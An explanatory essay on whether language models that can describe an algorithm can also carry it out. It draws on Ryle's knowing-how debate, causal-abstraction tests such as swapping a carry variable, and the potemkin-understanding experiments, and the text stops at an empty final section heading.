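# Knowing About an Algorithm and Running It: How to Judge Claims About Neural Networks

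## The difference between knowing about a procedure and being able to carry it out

A procedure, or algorithm, is a fixed series of steps that leads from an input to a result. In column addition, for example, you write one number under the other, add the digits in each column starting from the right, and carry a one to the next column whenever a sum reaches ten. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, including explanations of many procedures, and they can usually repeat or rephrase those explanations. A model that can explain a procedure may not be able to carry it out, but arguments about how intelligent these systems are often treat these two abilities as the same.

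A pocket calculator and a sheet of paper listing the sums of all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 100 both give 85 for 47 plus 38. A program that can only print the rules of column addition gives a paragraph about carrying instead. For 4,700 plus 3,800, only the calculator gives the answer. But the calculator cannot display the rules of addition, and a child who had never added would learn more from the program.

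It helps to ask three things about any such system:

- Can it describe the procedure?
- Can it get the procedure's results, including results for inputs it has not met before?
- Does it get those results by that procedure?

The rule-printing program can describe column addition but can't produce sums. The sheet of sums gives answers within its range, but looking up a row and a column isn't adding. The calculator gives answers for any numbers that fit its display, but this doesn't show whether it uses column addition. Its chip does carry, but it may do so in binary, in which case somebody has to decide how closely its steps must match column addition to count as the same procedure.

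Declarative knowledge is knowledge that a system shows by stating it, and procedural knowledge is knowledge that it shows by performing a task. A system executes an algorithm when it goes through the algorithm's steps and those steps produce the output. Recall is reproducing a stored answer or explanation.

### A parable about stored sums

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and its risks, wrote a story about something very like the sheet of sums. In *Artificial Addition*, people have evolved an inborn ability to add but don't know how it works. Experts make calculators by typing in arithmetical facts for numbers from zero to one hundred, so two hundred plus two hundred produces an error message. Philosophers conclude that machines only simulate addition. Other experts build calculators that handle only the numbers between twenty and thirty, and the best people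 in the field think a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old is at least a century away.

Yudkowsky compares the devices to tape recorders. A person who can add tells the machine that twenty-one plus sixteen equals thirty-seven, and the machine repeats the sentence without containing the process that produced it. He likens this to a student who hears from a physicist that light is waves and repeats the words whenever someone asks what light is made of. The experts in the story don't see that numbers have internal structure. A real processor can add large numbers because it treats each one as an ordered string of 32 bits. In the story's machines, "thirty-seven" is an opaque label, and entering more facts about such labels never produces a machine that can add.

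Yudkowsky's parable about calculators includes, among the schemes he expects to fail, a machine that reads natural language and downloads millions of arithmetical assertions from the Internet. That is close to a description of a language model, but the parable doesn't establish that language models only replay human knowledge. Its calculators gain more facts while the machinery that consults those facts stays the same. Training a neural network changes the machinery itself, so a network trained on many sums might develop a mechanism for adding, or it might only store a large, imprecise table of sums. The parable gives no way to tell in advance which will happen.

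### Knowing how and knowing that

*Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle's 1945 presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, is the classic philosophical treatment of this difference. Ryle argues against the doctrine, which he calls intellectualist, that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers some true proposition about how to act. As a counterexample, he imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly.

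An intellectualist can reply that the opponent knew the maxims only by rote and failed to think of the relevant one at the right moment. Ryle answers that people can also do well or badly at thinking of the relevant maxim and seeing how it fits the position on the board. This leads to his regress argument. Suppose that applying a rule intelligently always means consulting a further rule about how to apply it. Consulting and applying that further rule intelligently would require another rule, and so on, so no one could ever begin. In *Acting Automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) gives an everyday version with instruction manuals. Anyone who follows a manual must already know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If all skill came from instructions, that knowledge would require a second manual, and so on.

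Column addition shows how the argument applies to a machine. A system that stores the sentence "If the column adds up to ten or more, carry one" still needs a mechanism that detects a sum of ten or more and changes the next column. In a calculator, circuits do this. Storing a second sentence about when to use the first does not supply the mechanism. Ryle makes the same point with a pupil, borrowed from Lewis Carroll, who accepts an argument's premises, its conclusion, and the teacher's added statement that the premises imply the conclusion, but still cannot see that the conclusion follows.

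Philosophers disagree about how much the regress proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives one reconstruction with four premises: doing anything involves using knowledge of how to do it; knowing how consists in knowing some proposition; using knowledge of a proposition requires contemplating it; and contemplating is itself something one does. The philosopher Carl Ginet rejected the third premise. A person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes, using the knowledge that this opens the door without formulating any proposition about it. If Ginet is right, Ryle refuted the idea that people silently recite a rule before each act, but not the idea that they can use knowledge of a rule without reciting it. Later philosophers have rebuilt the regress on weaker premises, and their opponents have answered that some of these versions would also refute Ryle's own account.

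Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001, partly with a grammatical argument. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" seems to have the same structure as "Hannah knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and knowing where to find a newspaper is knowing a fact that answers a question. So, on their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle when there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride.

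A learner can watch a swimmer, be correctly told by the instructor "that is a way in which you could swim too", believe it, and still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson therefore add the condition that Hannah must know the fact "under a practical mode of presentation". This condition is meant to exclude people like Sue from *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, who has read lots of books about riding a bicycle.

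Critics suspect that "practical" here just means "in the way that people who know how to do something know it". Glick's *Practical modes of presentation* (2015) argues that the added condition cannot solve the problem. Carlotta Pavese has made the most definite attempt to say what "practical" means, using computer programs as a model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. On her account, a system represents a task practically when it represents the task as instructions that break down into elementary operations the system can perform and combine as required. This condition is usable for machines, whether or not it is a good theory of human skill. For example, an English description of column addition works as a procedure for a system only if the system can add two digits, keep track of the carry and move to the next column in the right order.

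More recently, Piccinini and Hetherington's *Knowing That as Knowing How* reverses intellectualism by treating knowledge of facts as a kind of knowing how. On their view, knowing a fact consists of abilities and their exercise: representing the fact, grounding that representation in how things are, using it to guide action when needed, and storing traces of it. A trace may be a configuration of connection weights in a neural network, the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another, rather than anything like a sentence.

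Piccinini and Hetherington also borrow a test from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A system that computes by executing stored instructions knows *that* those are the operations to perform, while a system whose circuits simply perform the operations knows *how* to perform them. They count the brain's basic competence as knowing how, because neuroscientists have found circuits that learning reshapes but nothing like a processor that fetches instructions from a separate memory. Ordinary computer processors, in their view, know nothing about arithmetic in an important sense, because the digits get their meaning from designers and users.

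For Ryle, the program that prints the rules of addition but cannot add is like the bad chess player, and giving it more maxims will not enable it to add. Stanley and Williamson could at most credit it with knowing a fact about addition in the wrong way. Piccinini and Hetherington have grounds to go further. If the power to guide action is part of knowing a fact, then a system that can do nothing with the rule does not even know that the rule is correct. Ryle comes close to this view at the end of his address, where he says that a man has knowledge as a museum does, rather than as a workshop does, if he can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but cannot use it to work out how far Oxford is from the next village.

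In Hetherington's earlier work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a woman knows that she is in France if she can assert it, justify it and answer related questions. Explaining is an ability too, and a program that explains addition well, to different people and in answer to new questions, does have that ability, though it is different from the ability to add.

The views disagree about what to call the program's condition, but none treats a correct description as enough for knowing how. Testing a machine doesn't require settling this dispute, though one disagreement does affect how to interpret the tests. Stanley and Williamson hold that someone can know how to do a thing and be unable to do it, as a pianist who has lost her arms may still know how to play. Their opponents would say that she still has the general ability but lacks the circumstances for using it. On either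 view, a performance can fail for reasons other than missing knowledge.

### The same gap in people

Ryle gives examples of people who have one kind of knowledge without the other. One person knows enough general truths about cooking or driving to teach it well but does it badly himself, while a clever cook has never considered a general truth about cooking. In psychology, the patient HM could form no new memories of facts or events after brain surgery, but over ten trials he got better at tracing a five-pointed star while looking only at its reflection in a mirror.

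Ball players, by contrast, can describe how they catch, but their description is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Michael Brownstein and Eliot Michaelson on how people catch. A catcher's eyes jump ahead of the ball one or more times during its flight, and these jumps help the catcher succeed, yet players believe that they watch the ball the whole time. Likewise, if a language model's explanation of how it does a task didn't match how it actually does it, the mismatch alone would not show that it lacked the skill.

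Declarative and procedural memory are less cleanly separated in the brain than many scientists took HM's case to show. HM needed someone to tell him what the task was at the start of each trial, which is declarative help, and Piccinini and Hetherington point to evidence that the brain systems behind the two kinds of memory overlap. It is safer to call knowledge "declarative" when a system shows it by stating it and "procedural" when a system shows it by doing something, and to leave open whether the two are stored separately.

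### What a language model does with text

A language model receives a text, the prompt, and continues it. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network combines these numbers with its weights, often many billions of them, in a fixed sequence of layers, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. This is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts another pass, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred passes.

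To set the network's weights, a training program gives the network a stretch of text, compares its probabilities for the next token with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave it. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is one half, and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Training lowers the total penalty over the whole collection of text.

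The penalty depends only on the probability the network assigns to the right token. After "47 + 38 =", a network that puts nearly all its probability on 85 gets almost no penalty, whether it has stored that sum or worked it out.

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, ask what sort of knowledge a network can gain from learning to predict text. Ordinary text contains many implicit tasks. For instance, a passage followed by "TL;DR" usually continues with a summary, and a network that recognises the task will predict the continuation better. Yildirim and Paul call the resulting ability to respond successfully to a wide range of prompts instrumental knowledge. They contrast it with worldly knowledge, which draws on an internal model of the things the text is about.

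They also give a reason to doubt the simplest form of the tape-recorder charge. The network has too few weights to store all the training text, so training has to compress it. One good way to compress a million sums is to find the rule that generates them. But they add that the same data can be compressed in many ways, and a network that can't store every sum can still store the common ones.

After this first stage, developers usually train the model further, on examples of good answers and with rewards for preferred ones. Its weights then normally stay fixed while people use it, but it can still pick things up from instructions or examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. It can also write intermediate steps before its answer, called a chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the input to later passes, much as a pupil doing addition can look at the carry she wrote down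 when she reaches the next column.

Fodor's test gives a mixed result for a language model. The weights are trained circuits, which count as knowing how by his standard. A procedure spelled out in the prompt, or in the model's own chain of thought, is more like a stored instruction, and the model still needs the trained circuits to follow it.

### Many descriptions, few complete runs

A school textbook gives the rule for column addition, two or three worked examples, and a page of exercises whose answers appear at the back without the steps. A computer science textbook explains a sorting method and shows it on a list of perhaps eight numbers. It doesn't print the run on ten thousand numbers, because a reader who has understood the short example doesn't need it. Hundreds of other books and web pages repeat the explanation in slightly different words. A network that learns to predict all this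 text therefore gets much more practice at continuing the explanation than at producing the intermediate states of a long run.

Worked additions also look less alike than explanations do. Two explanations of carrying share most of their vocabulary, while two long additions may share hardly any digits, and there are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers to add. A child sees equally few examples, but she also has an exercise book and a teacher who marks it. Ryle thought that no amount of instruction could replace exercises and correction, because people can't acquire a method just by being told truths. He described written rules as "banisters for toddlers", aids for learners who are going to practise.

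This argument is based on what textbooks look like, and it will hold better for some procedures than for others. The web contains a vast number of solved school arithmetic problems but fewer complete traces of a search method. Next-token prediction itself is also not to blame. Yildirim and Paul describe an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on more than a million randomly generated games of Othello. The training data contained only moves, with no description of the rules, yet the model learned to produce legal moves. The researchers could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that internal representation, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

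Like the pocket calculator, that model can carry out a procedure it cannot describe, since it plays legally but cannot say what a legal move is. However, its training data covered a small, closed world unusually densely, with a separate token for every square, and Yildirim and Paul doubt that everyday text covers most subjects comparably. Developers can partly compensate by generating step-by-step examples of a procedure being carried out, or by rewarding a model for correct answers to problems it has to work through. The gap between knowing about a procedure and being able to carry it out therefore depends a good deal on what training a model's developers provided beyond textbooks.

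## What it takes to say that a network implements an algorithm

Suppose a developer has trained a network on worked examples until it adds two-digit numbers almost without error. Someone who says that the network does column addition may mean only that it gives the right sums, or may mean that something inside it does the job of the carry. An experimenter has to decide which claim to test before running the experiment, because otherwise almost any result can count as a success.

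### Why correct outputs are not enough

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, gives a small example. A network receives 1, 2, 3 and 4 and returns 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might compute 2x + 2, doubling the input and then adding two, or 2(x + 1), adding one and then doubling. The two formulas agree for every number, so testing more inputs cannot show which one the network uses. Only the intermediate results differ. For x = 3, doubling first gives 6 on the way to 8, while adding first gives 4.

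In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a more extreme case, a machine that converses by looking up everything said so far in an enormous stored list and giving the reply listed there. The number of possible conversations of a limited length is finite, so such a list could exist in principle, and the machine could converse for that long as well as an intelligent person. The intelligence in its replies would come entirely from whoever wrote the list. A table of this kind can match any finite behaviour, including any finite set of test results.

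How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the table. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a network with billions of weights could easily store all their sums. To store the 10²⁰ or so sums of ten-digit numbers, a network with a trillion weights would have to fit a hundred million sums into each weight. Size can therefore rule out a complete table, but not a partial one. It also doesn't help us choose between compact procedures such as 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1).

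### Why a free mapping proves too much

One remedy is to require that the system's internal workings match the algorithm too. An early version of this idea required a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states, such that whenever the computation moves from one state to the next, the system moves between the corresponding states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites a 1967 paper by the philosopher Hilary Putnam for this version.

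Putnam himself argued in 1988 that this standard is far too easy to satisfy. A computer adding 27 and 35 reads the digits, adds the units, carries one and adds the tens. A stone lying in the sun warms up a little from moment to moment, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If we call the stone's first state "reading the digits", its second "adding the units", and so on, every transition in the computation has a matching transition in the stone. By this standard, the stone has added 27 and 35, and with different labels it has multiplied them. John Searle argued similarly in 1992 that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements will have the structure of a word-processing program.

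David Chalmers replied in a 1996 paper on whether a rock implements every finite-state automaton (a simple abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states). The stone's labels cover only the run that happened. If the computer had been given 21 + 34 instead, it would not have carried, but nothing about the stone determines what it would have done with that input. Chalmers therefore requires the mapping to hold also for inputs and transitions that did not occur.

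Putnam's argument treats each state of the computation as a single label. Chalmers divides the state into components, such as a units digit and a carry, and also requires each component to have its own physical counterpart. These counterparts must affect one another as the components do. In an adding machine, then, some part must stand for the carry, and changing that part must change the tens digit.

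### Davies's three grades

The philosopher Martin Davies asked in 1990 what it would take for a neural network to know a rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out his answer, which has three grades:

- A system conforms to a rule if its inputs and outputs fit the rule, whatever happens in between.
- A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule is written down nowhere in it, but some structure inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour.
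- A system represents a rule explicitly if it stores the rule, retrieves it and uses it to get from input to output.

A sheet of stored sums only conforms to the rule for carrying. A pocket calculator has tacit knowledge of the rule, because it uses the same carry circuits in every sum that needs them. A program that looks up the sentence "carry one" in a file and acts on it represents the rule explicitly.

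The middle grade, tacit knowledge, depends on a common cause. Budding's example is a network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". If one internal mechanism handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the network has tacit knowledge of where the tower is. If it has stored each sentence and its ending separately, it merely conforms. An experimenter can test this by altering the mechanism behind one answer and checking whether the answers to all the Eiffel Tower sentences change or only that one. This also answers a worry W. V. Quine raised in 1970 about tacit rules of grammar. Many different sets of rules fit what a speaker says, and if the speaker can't state any of them, it is hard to see what could make one set the real one.

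Davies doubted that typical neural networks reach the middle grade. For one mechanism to handle every input about coffee, those inputs must share a property that activates it. But these networks represent a concept as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the patterns have no identical element in common, there is no guarantee that the same mechanism handles every input.

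Budding replies that the inputs don't need to share an identical element. A language model represents words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, and that similarity may be enough to send two inputs through the same mechanism. Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They looked for the place where a language model stored facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and edited the weights there so that the model put the tower in another city. The model then also gave the new answer to paraphrased prompts, and its answers about unrelated things mostly stayed the same.

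This is some evidence of a common cause, but the edits did not always work for paraphrases and sometimes disturbed other facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that editing other locations worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored at the edited location. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The evidence also concerns single facts, whereas the steps of an algorithm depend on one another. For a carrying rule, one common cause would have to be active in 27 + 35, 48 + 14 and 19 + 76 but not in 21 + 34, and it would have to pass its result to the step that adds the tens.

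### Causal abstraction and the carry swap

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory that makes this requirement exact. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule that gives its value in terms of other variables. A network is a causal model with a very large number of variables, its activations, which are the numbers it computes during a forward pass. Column addition is a much smaller one. If the two numbers have tens digits a₁ and b₁ and units digits a₀ and b₀, the procedure is:

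- units digit: u = (a₀ + b₀) mod 10, the last digit of the sum
- carry: c = 1 if a₀ + b₀ is at least 10, and otherwise 0
- tens: t = a₁ + b₁ + c
- answer: 10t + u

To claim that a network implements this algorithm, a researcher first proposes an alignment. The alignment assigns a group of activations to each variable, with no overlap between groups, and specifies which values of the group for c count as 0 and which as 1. Many activations may belong to no group.

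The claim is then that interventions have the same effect at both levels. Let L be the network, H the algorithm and i a change to the network's activations. Let ω(i) be the corresponding change to the algorithm, and let τ translate the network's states into the algorithm's. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in an agreed set. In other words, changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm and running that.

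The usual test is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations that supposedly hold a variable. She then runs it on another input, the base, and overwrites the same activations with the recorded ones. She changes nothing else in the base run, and the later layers compute their results from the altered activations.

Take 27 + 35 as the base. The units add up to 12, so u is 2 and c is 1, the tens add up to 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 62. In the source, 21 + 34, the units add up to 5, so c is 0. If the experimenter puts this 0 in place of the 1, the tens come to 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 while the units digit remains 2. A network that uses a carry variable in the proposed place should now answer 52, which is wrong for both sums. Other swaps give further predictions:

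| Base | Source of the carry | Carry put in | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 35 = 62 | 21 + 34 | 0 | 52 |
| 27 + 35 = 62 | 19 + 76 | 1 | 62 |
| 21 + 34 = 55 | 27 + 35 | 1 | 65 |

The swap with 19 + 76 is a control. Both sums carry, so the answer should stay the same even though all the digits differ. If the answer changes, the activations hold something besides the carry.

Wrong results are informative too. If the network still answers 62 after receiving the carry from 21 + 34, the experimenter has probably picked activations that don't hold the carry, or that later layers don't use. If it answers 55, the swap has copied over the source's whole answer. An answer such as 17 suggests that the swap has disrupted the network.

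Researchers summarise the results of many swaps as interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. When the base and the source are the same sum, the swap changes nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues check the method on a task small enough to test completely. A network sees two pairs of shapes and must answer yes if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. The algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs. There are therefore 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping each intermediate result alone, and 531,441 for swapping both at once. The researchers set one network's weights by hand to follow the algorithm, and it agreed with the algorithm in every case.

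But in a network that had learned the same task from examples, Atticus Geiger and co-workers could not find separate groups of activations for the two intermediate results. They found a match only after rotating the activations, which means describing them along new axes, each a weighted mixture of the old ones. Distributed alignment search finds the rotation by training it so that the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm would give.

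### Any algorithm in any network

The search for a good description of the activations brings back Putnam's problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the search may use any reversible map, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that does the task. The proof needs some fairly weak assumptions. The possible inputs must form a list, which may be infinite. Every layer must keep enough information to identify the input, and for each possible output, it must have some state that leads to it. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

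Roughly, this works because an unrestricted map can do the algorithm's computation itself. The activations contain enough information to identify both sums, so the map can compute what column addition would give after the swap and then output activations that make the rest of the network produce that answer. The network doesn't need to compute a carry for this, just as the stone didn't once somebody had chosen the labels.

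Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained such maps. Their task was to supply the recipient's name at the end of a sentence in which two people find something and one gives it to the other. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. When the maps were limited to rotations and similar linear changes, this accuracy rose roughly in step with the language model's ability at the task as the model was trained.

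Geiger, Harding and Icard read the theorem as a stronger version of the old triviality argument. The mapping meets Chalmers's requirements, since it covers counterfactual inputs and respects separate parts. They are inclined to accept that the network does, in a minimal sense, implement all these algorithms, but that most of these true statements explain very little. They think a good explanation predicts what the system will do in cases nobody has looked at yet.

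That position is consistent, but it means that saying a network "implements" an algorithm tells us almost nothing about that particular network. For judging claims, it is more useful to reserve the word for a match that also holds for inputs and interventions not used to find it. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested a flexible map on sentences with names absent from its training examples, the map failed. A real mechanism should do better on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a network that decides whether a price lies between two numbers. A mechanism found with prices in Canadian dollars should also work for prices in Turkish lira.

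### Limits on the mapping

Many researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, partly because a later layer can easily use information that a linear map can read out. But this restriction could make them miss a real mechanism, because some networks store information in other ways. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences encode a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction.

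Linear maps can also seem to reveal mechanisms that aren't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the carry swap on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. In one example, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 = 91 with the carry from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Rotations alone did not reliably produce the predicted answers. A slightly more flexible linear map worked much better, so the model looked as if it had a carry variable.

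They then removed the two directions in the activations that the map had found. If the model had been using them to carry, its accuracy should have dropped sharply, but it fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. They argue that the map had joined two unrelated directions. Activations along the first differ between sums that carry and sums that don't, while changes along the second shift the answer up or down by ten. The model need not use the first to set the second, but the map links them, so a swap along the combined direction changes the answer as column addition requires. The same method worked for shifts other than ten, which have nothing to do with carrying.

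To show how easily this happens, Sutter, Yao and colleagues searched another model, Pythia 1B, for an absurd rule that puts a singular verb after "the man" and a plural verb after "the woman". The swaps worked for that rule too. Anyone who reports a successful swap should therefore run the same search for an absurd rule, and should check whether removing the supposed variable harms performance. The removal test can also mislead, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part. The Llama result doesn't show that the model has no carry, because the model may hold one in a form that these maps can't find.

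### Short descriptions and the level of detail

A claim can also go wrong by leaving open how detailed the match has to be. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, illustrates this with Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. Given 48 and 18, one version subtracts 18 from 48 until the result is smaller than 18, which gives 30 and then 12. It repeats this with 18 and 12 and ends with 6. Another version replaces 48 with its remainder after division by 18, which is also 12, without specifying how to find the remainder.

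Seiller defines an algorithm as a diagram of steps with a named operation on each arrow. A program implements the algorithm if it can be made by replacing each named operation with code that performs it. Repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder, so every program for the subtracting version of Euclid's algorithm also implements the remainder version. A program that finds remainders by long division implements only the remainder version. One program can therefore implement many algorithms, and we can say which one it uses only after choosing a level of detail. A network that adds numbers might likewise compute a units digit, a carry and a tens digit, but decide whether to carry in a way that no pupil would recognise.

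At the finest level, any network implements the complete list of its matrix multiplications. Seiller considers this uninformative and proposes that a useful algorithm must be much shorter than the program. Formally, size(A) ≤ f(size(P)), where A is the algorithm, P is the program and f grows more slowly than the program's size. A counting argument shows that the share of programs with an algorithm this short approaches zero as programs get larger.

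This result means that nobody should assume a trained network has a short description. It doesn't show that trained networks lack one, because training doesn't pick networks at random from all possible programs. Seiller also leaves the choice of f open, and without it the condition sets no limit for any particular network. The idea still helps against gerrymandered mappings. If the map from activations to carry is itself more complicated than addition, the short description leaves out most of the computation.

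### Speed of learning

Morrison proposes looking at what a network can easily learn next. Suppose it has learned 2x + 2 and must now learn 4x + 2. If it doubles x and then adds two, it needs only one adjustment, from doubling to multiplying by four. If it adds one and then doubles, it needs two adjustments, because 4x + 2 is 4(x + ½). For 4x + 4, which is 4(x + 1), the first method needs two adjustments and the second needs one. A network that has memorised its four outputs has to change each of them in either case.

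Morrison trained two small networks with the same architecture but different starting weights on 2x + 2, and then on six related formulas. One learned formulas like 4x + 4 faster, and the other learned formulas like 4x + 2 faster. Morrison concludes that the first may implement 2(x + 1) but not 2x + 2 and the second may do the reverse, a difference their answers on the original task did not reveal.

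Morrison goes further and defines implementation by learning speed. A network's algorithm then depends partly on its training data and on the rule that adjusts its weights, which Morrison accepts. This is odd for a language model whose weights no longer change, because two copies with identical weights would count as running different algorithms if their developers planned to retrain them differently. Learning speed seems better used as evidence, alongside the results of swaps and removals.

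### A template for a testable claim

"The model has learned addition" is too vague to test. A usable claim answers four questions:

- Which algorithm? Column addition with a carry, for example, as opposed to any method that gives correct sums.
- Which inputs? All pairs of two-digit numbers, say, written as digits, including pairs that the researcher did not use to find the mechanism.
- Which level of detail? The units digit, the carry and the tens might have to match, while the way the network adds two single digits may be left open.
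- Which part of the system? This may be a set of activations in one layer, the whole forward pass, or the model together with the steps it writes down or a tool it calls.

A complete claim about the carry might be that when the model adds two-digit numbers written as digits, it computes a carry, represents it along a particular linear direction in the activations of layer 20, and uses it to get the tens digit. The claim would also include two predictions. In at least 95% of cases, swapping the values along this direction between sums not used to find it should change the tens digit by one if the carries differ and leave it unchanged if they agree. Removing the direction should cause errors in sums that carry.

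The researcher chooses the 95% threshold, and should do so before seeing the results. If the model still answers 62 for 27 + 35 after the swap, and most of its other answers also stay the same, the claim about layer 20 is false. The model may still compute the carry elsewhere, or add correctly by another method.

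## What a correct explanation shows about the ability to apply it

Most people who have to judge a language model can't swap its activations, so they ask it how to do something. If the explanation is clear and correct, they tend to assume that the model can also do it. That assumption is usually right about people. Whether it is right about a model depends on how often a system that can't carry out a procedure would still explain it correctly.

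### The weight of a correct statement

Suppose that 90% of people who can do long division can also state the method, while only 10% of people who can't do it can state it. (These numbers are invented.) In a group of 200 people, half of whom can do long division, 90 of those who can do it and 10 of those who can't would state the method correctly. Of these 100 people, 90 can do long division, so a correct statement raises our confidence that a person can do it from 50% to 90%.

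A training set drawn from a large part of the web includes hundreds of explanations of long division. Suppose that 99% of the models that can do long division state the method correctly, and so do 95% of the models that can't. Out of 200 models, again half of them capable, 194 now state it correctly, and 99 of those can do long division. A correct explanation therefore raises our confidence that a model can do long division only from 50% to 51%.

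The general rule is

odds after = odds before × P(correct statement | can do it) / P(correct statement | can't do it)

This fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is 9 for the people and about 1.04 for the models. A correct explanation would therefore raise someone's confidence that a model can apply the algorithm from 80% to 81%. A wrong explanation would be stronger evidence, since only 1% of the capable models and 5% of the others give one. It would lower someone's confidence from 50% to 17%.

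The ratio varies by procedure. Suppose a company numbers its invoices by its own method and has never published a description of it. A model that explains the method after seeing only the program code has had to work it out from that code. Few models that couldn't follow the method would manage that, so the explanation is better evidence that the model can follow it.

### Why exams work for people

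*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this argument, using the example of the haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to the concept, including possible definitions and possible poems. An interpretation of the concept is a function f from X to {0, 1} that assigns 1 to the texts it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. The one correct interpretation is f\*.

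People could in principle misunderstand haiku in countless ways, but in practice they make only a few kinds of mistake. Someone who believes that the middle line has eight syllables will get the definition wrong and will get their own haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the error. If F_h is the set of interpretations that people may hold, a keystone set S is a minimal set of questions such that

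if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

Anyone who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore have the concept right. But this guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h. The set for language models, F_l, may contain an interpretation that agrees with f\* on every keystone question but differs from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages, and they call each text that the model gets wrong a potemkin. They conclude that an exam for people is a valid test of models if F_l = F_h. A weaker condition is enough, namely that every interpretation in F_l is also in F_h.

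Mancoridis and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when writing in that scheme, and then seemed to recognise that its words did not rhyme. They think no person would give this combination of answers.

A keystone set is an extreme case of the long-division example. Nobody who lacks the concept passes, so the likelihood ratio is infinite. With real exams, some people who lack the concept do pass. Ryle's bad chess player could recite every maxim, and many students memorise definitions. But the argument requires only that people who lack a skill pass much less often than models that lack it.

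### The potemkin experiment

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model first defined each concept, and the researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- Classification: decide whether something is an example of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme.
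- Generation: write an example that meets given conditions, such as a game in which particular players have a strictly dominant strategy.
- Editing: change a text so that it becomes, or stops being, an example, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate, which counts wrong answers about concepts the model had defined correctly, was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

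The first of these figures is double the actual error rate, which was about 28%. A model that guesses at random gets half of the yes-or-no classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. The caption to the results mentions doubling only for classification, so the models did get 40% of the generation and editing tasks wrong. One critic on an internet forum complained that the doubling inflates the results and halved all three figures, to 28%, 20% and 20%, but the standard errors support the caption. Each model generated 32 examples, about 30 of them for concepts it had defined correctly. An error rate p measured on n answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.09 for p = 0.43 and n = 30. Meta's Llama 3.3 has a generation rate of 0.43 with a standard error of 0.09. If 0.43 were a doubled figure, the standard error would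 have to be about 0.15.

Even without those tasks, the 94.2% figure limits what a correct definition could show. Nearly every definition was correct, so the definitions could hardly separate the concepts a model could use from the ones it couldn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model can apply a concept, given that it defined it correctly, is at most the probability before seeing the definition divided by 0.942. For these models and concepts, a correct definition could raise a probability of 50% to at most 53%.

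### What the experiment leaves open

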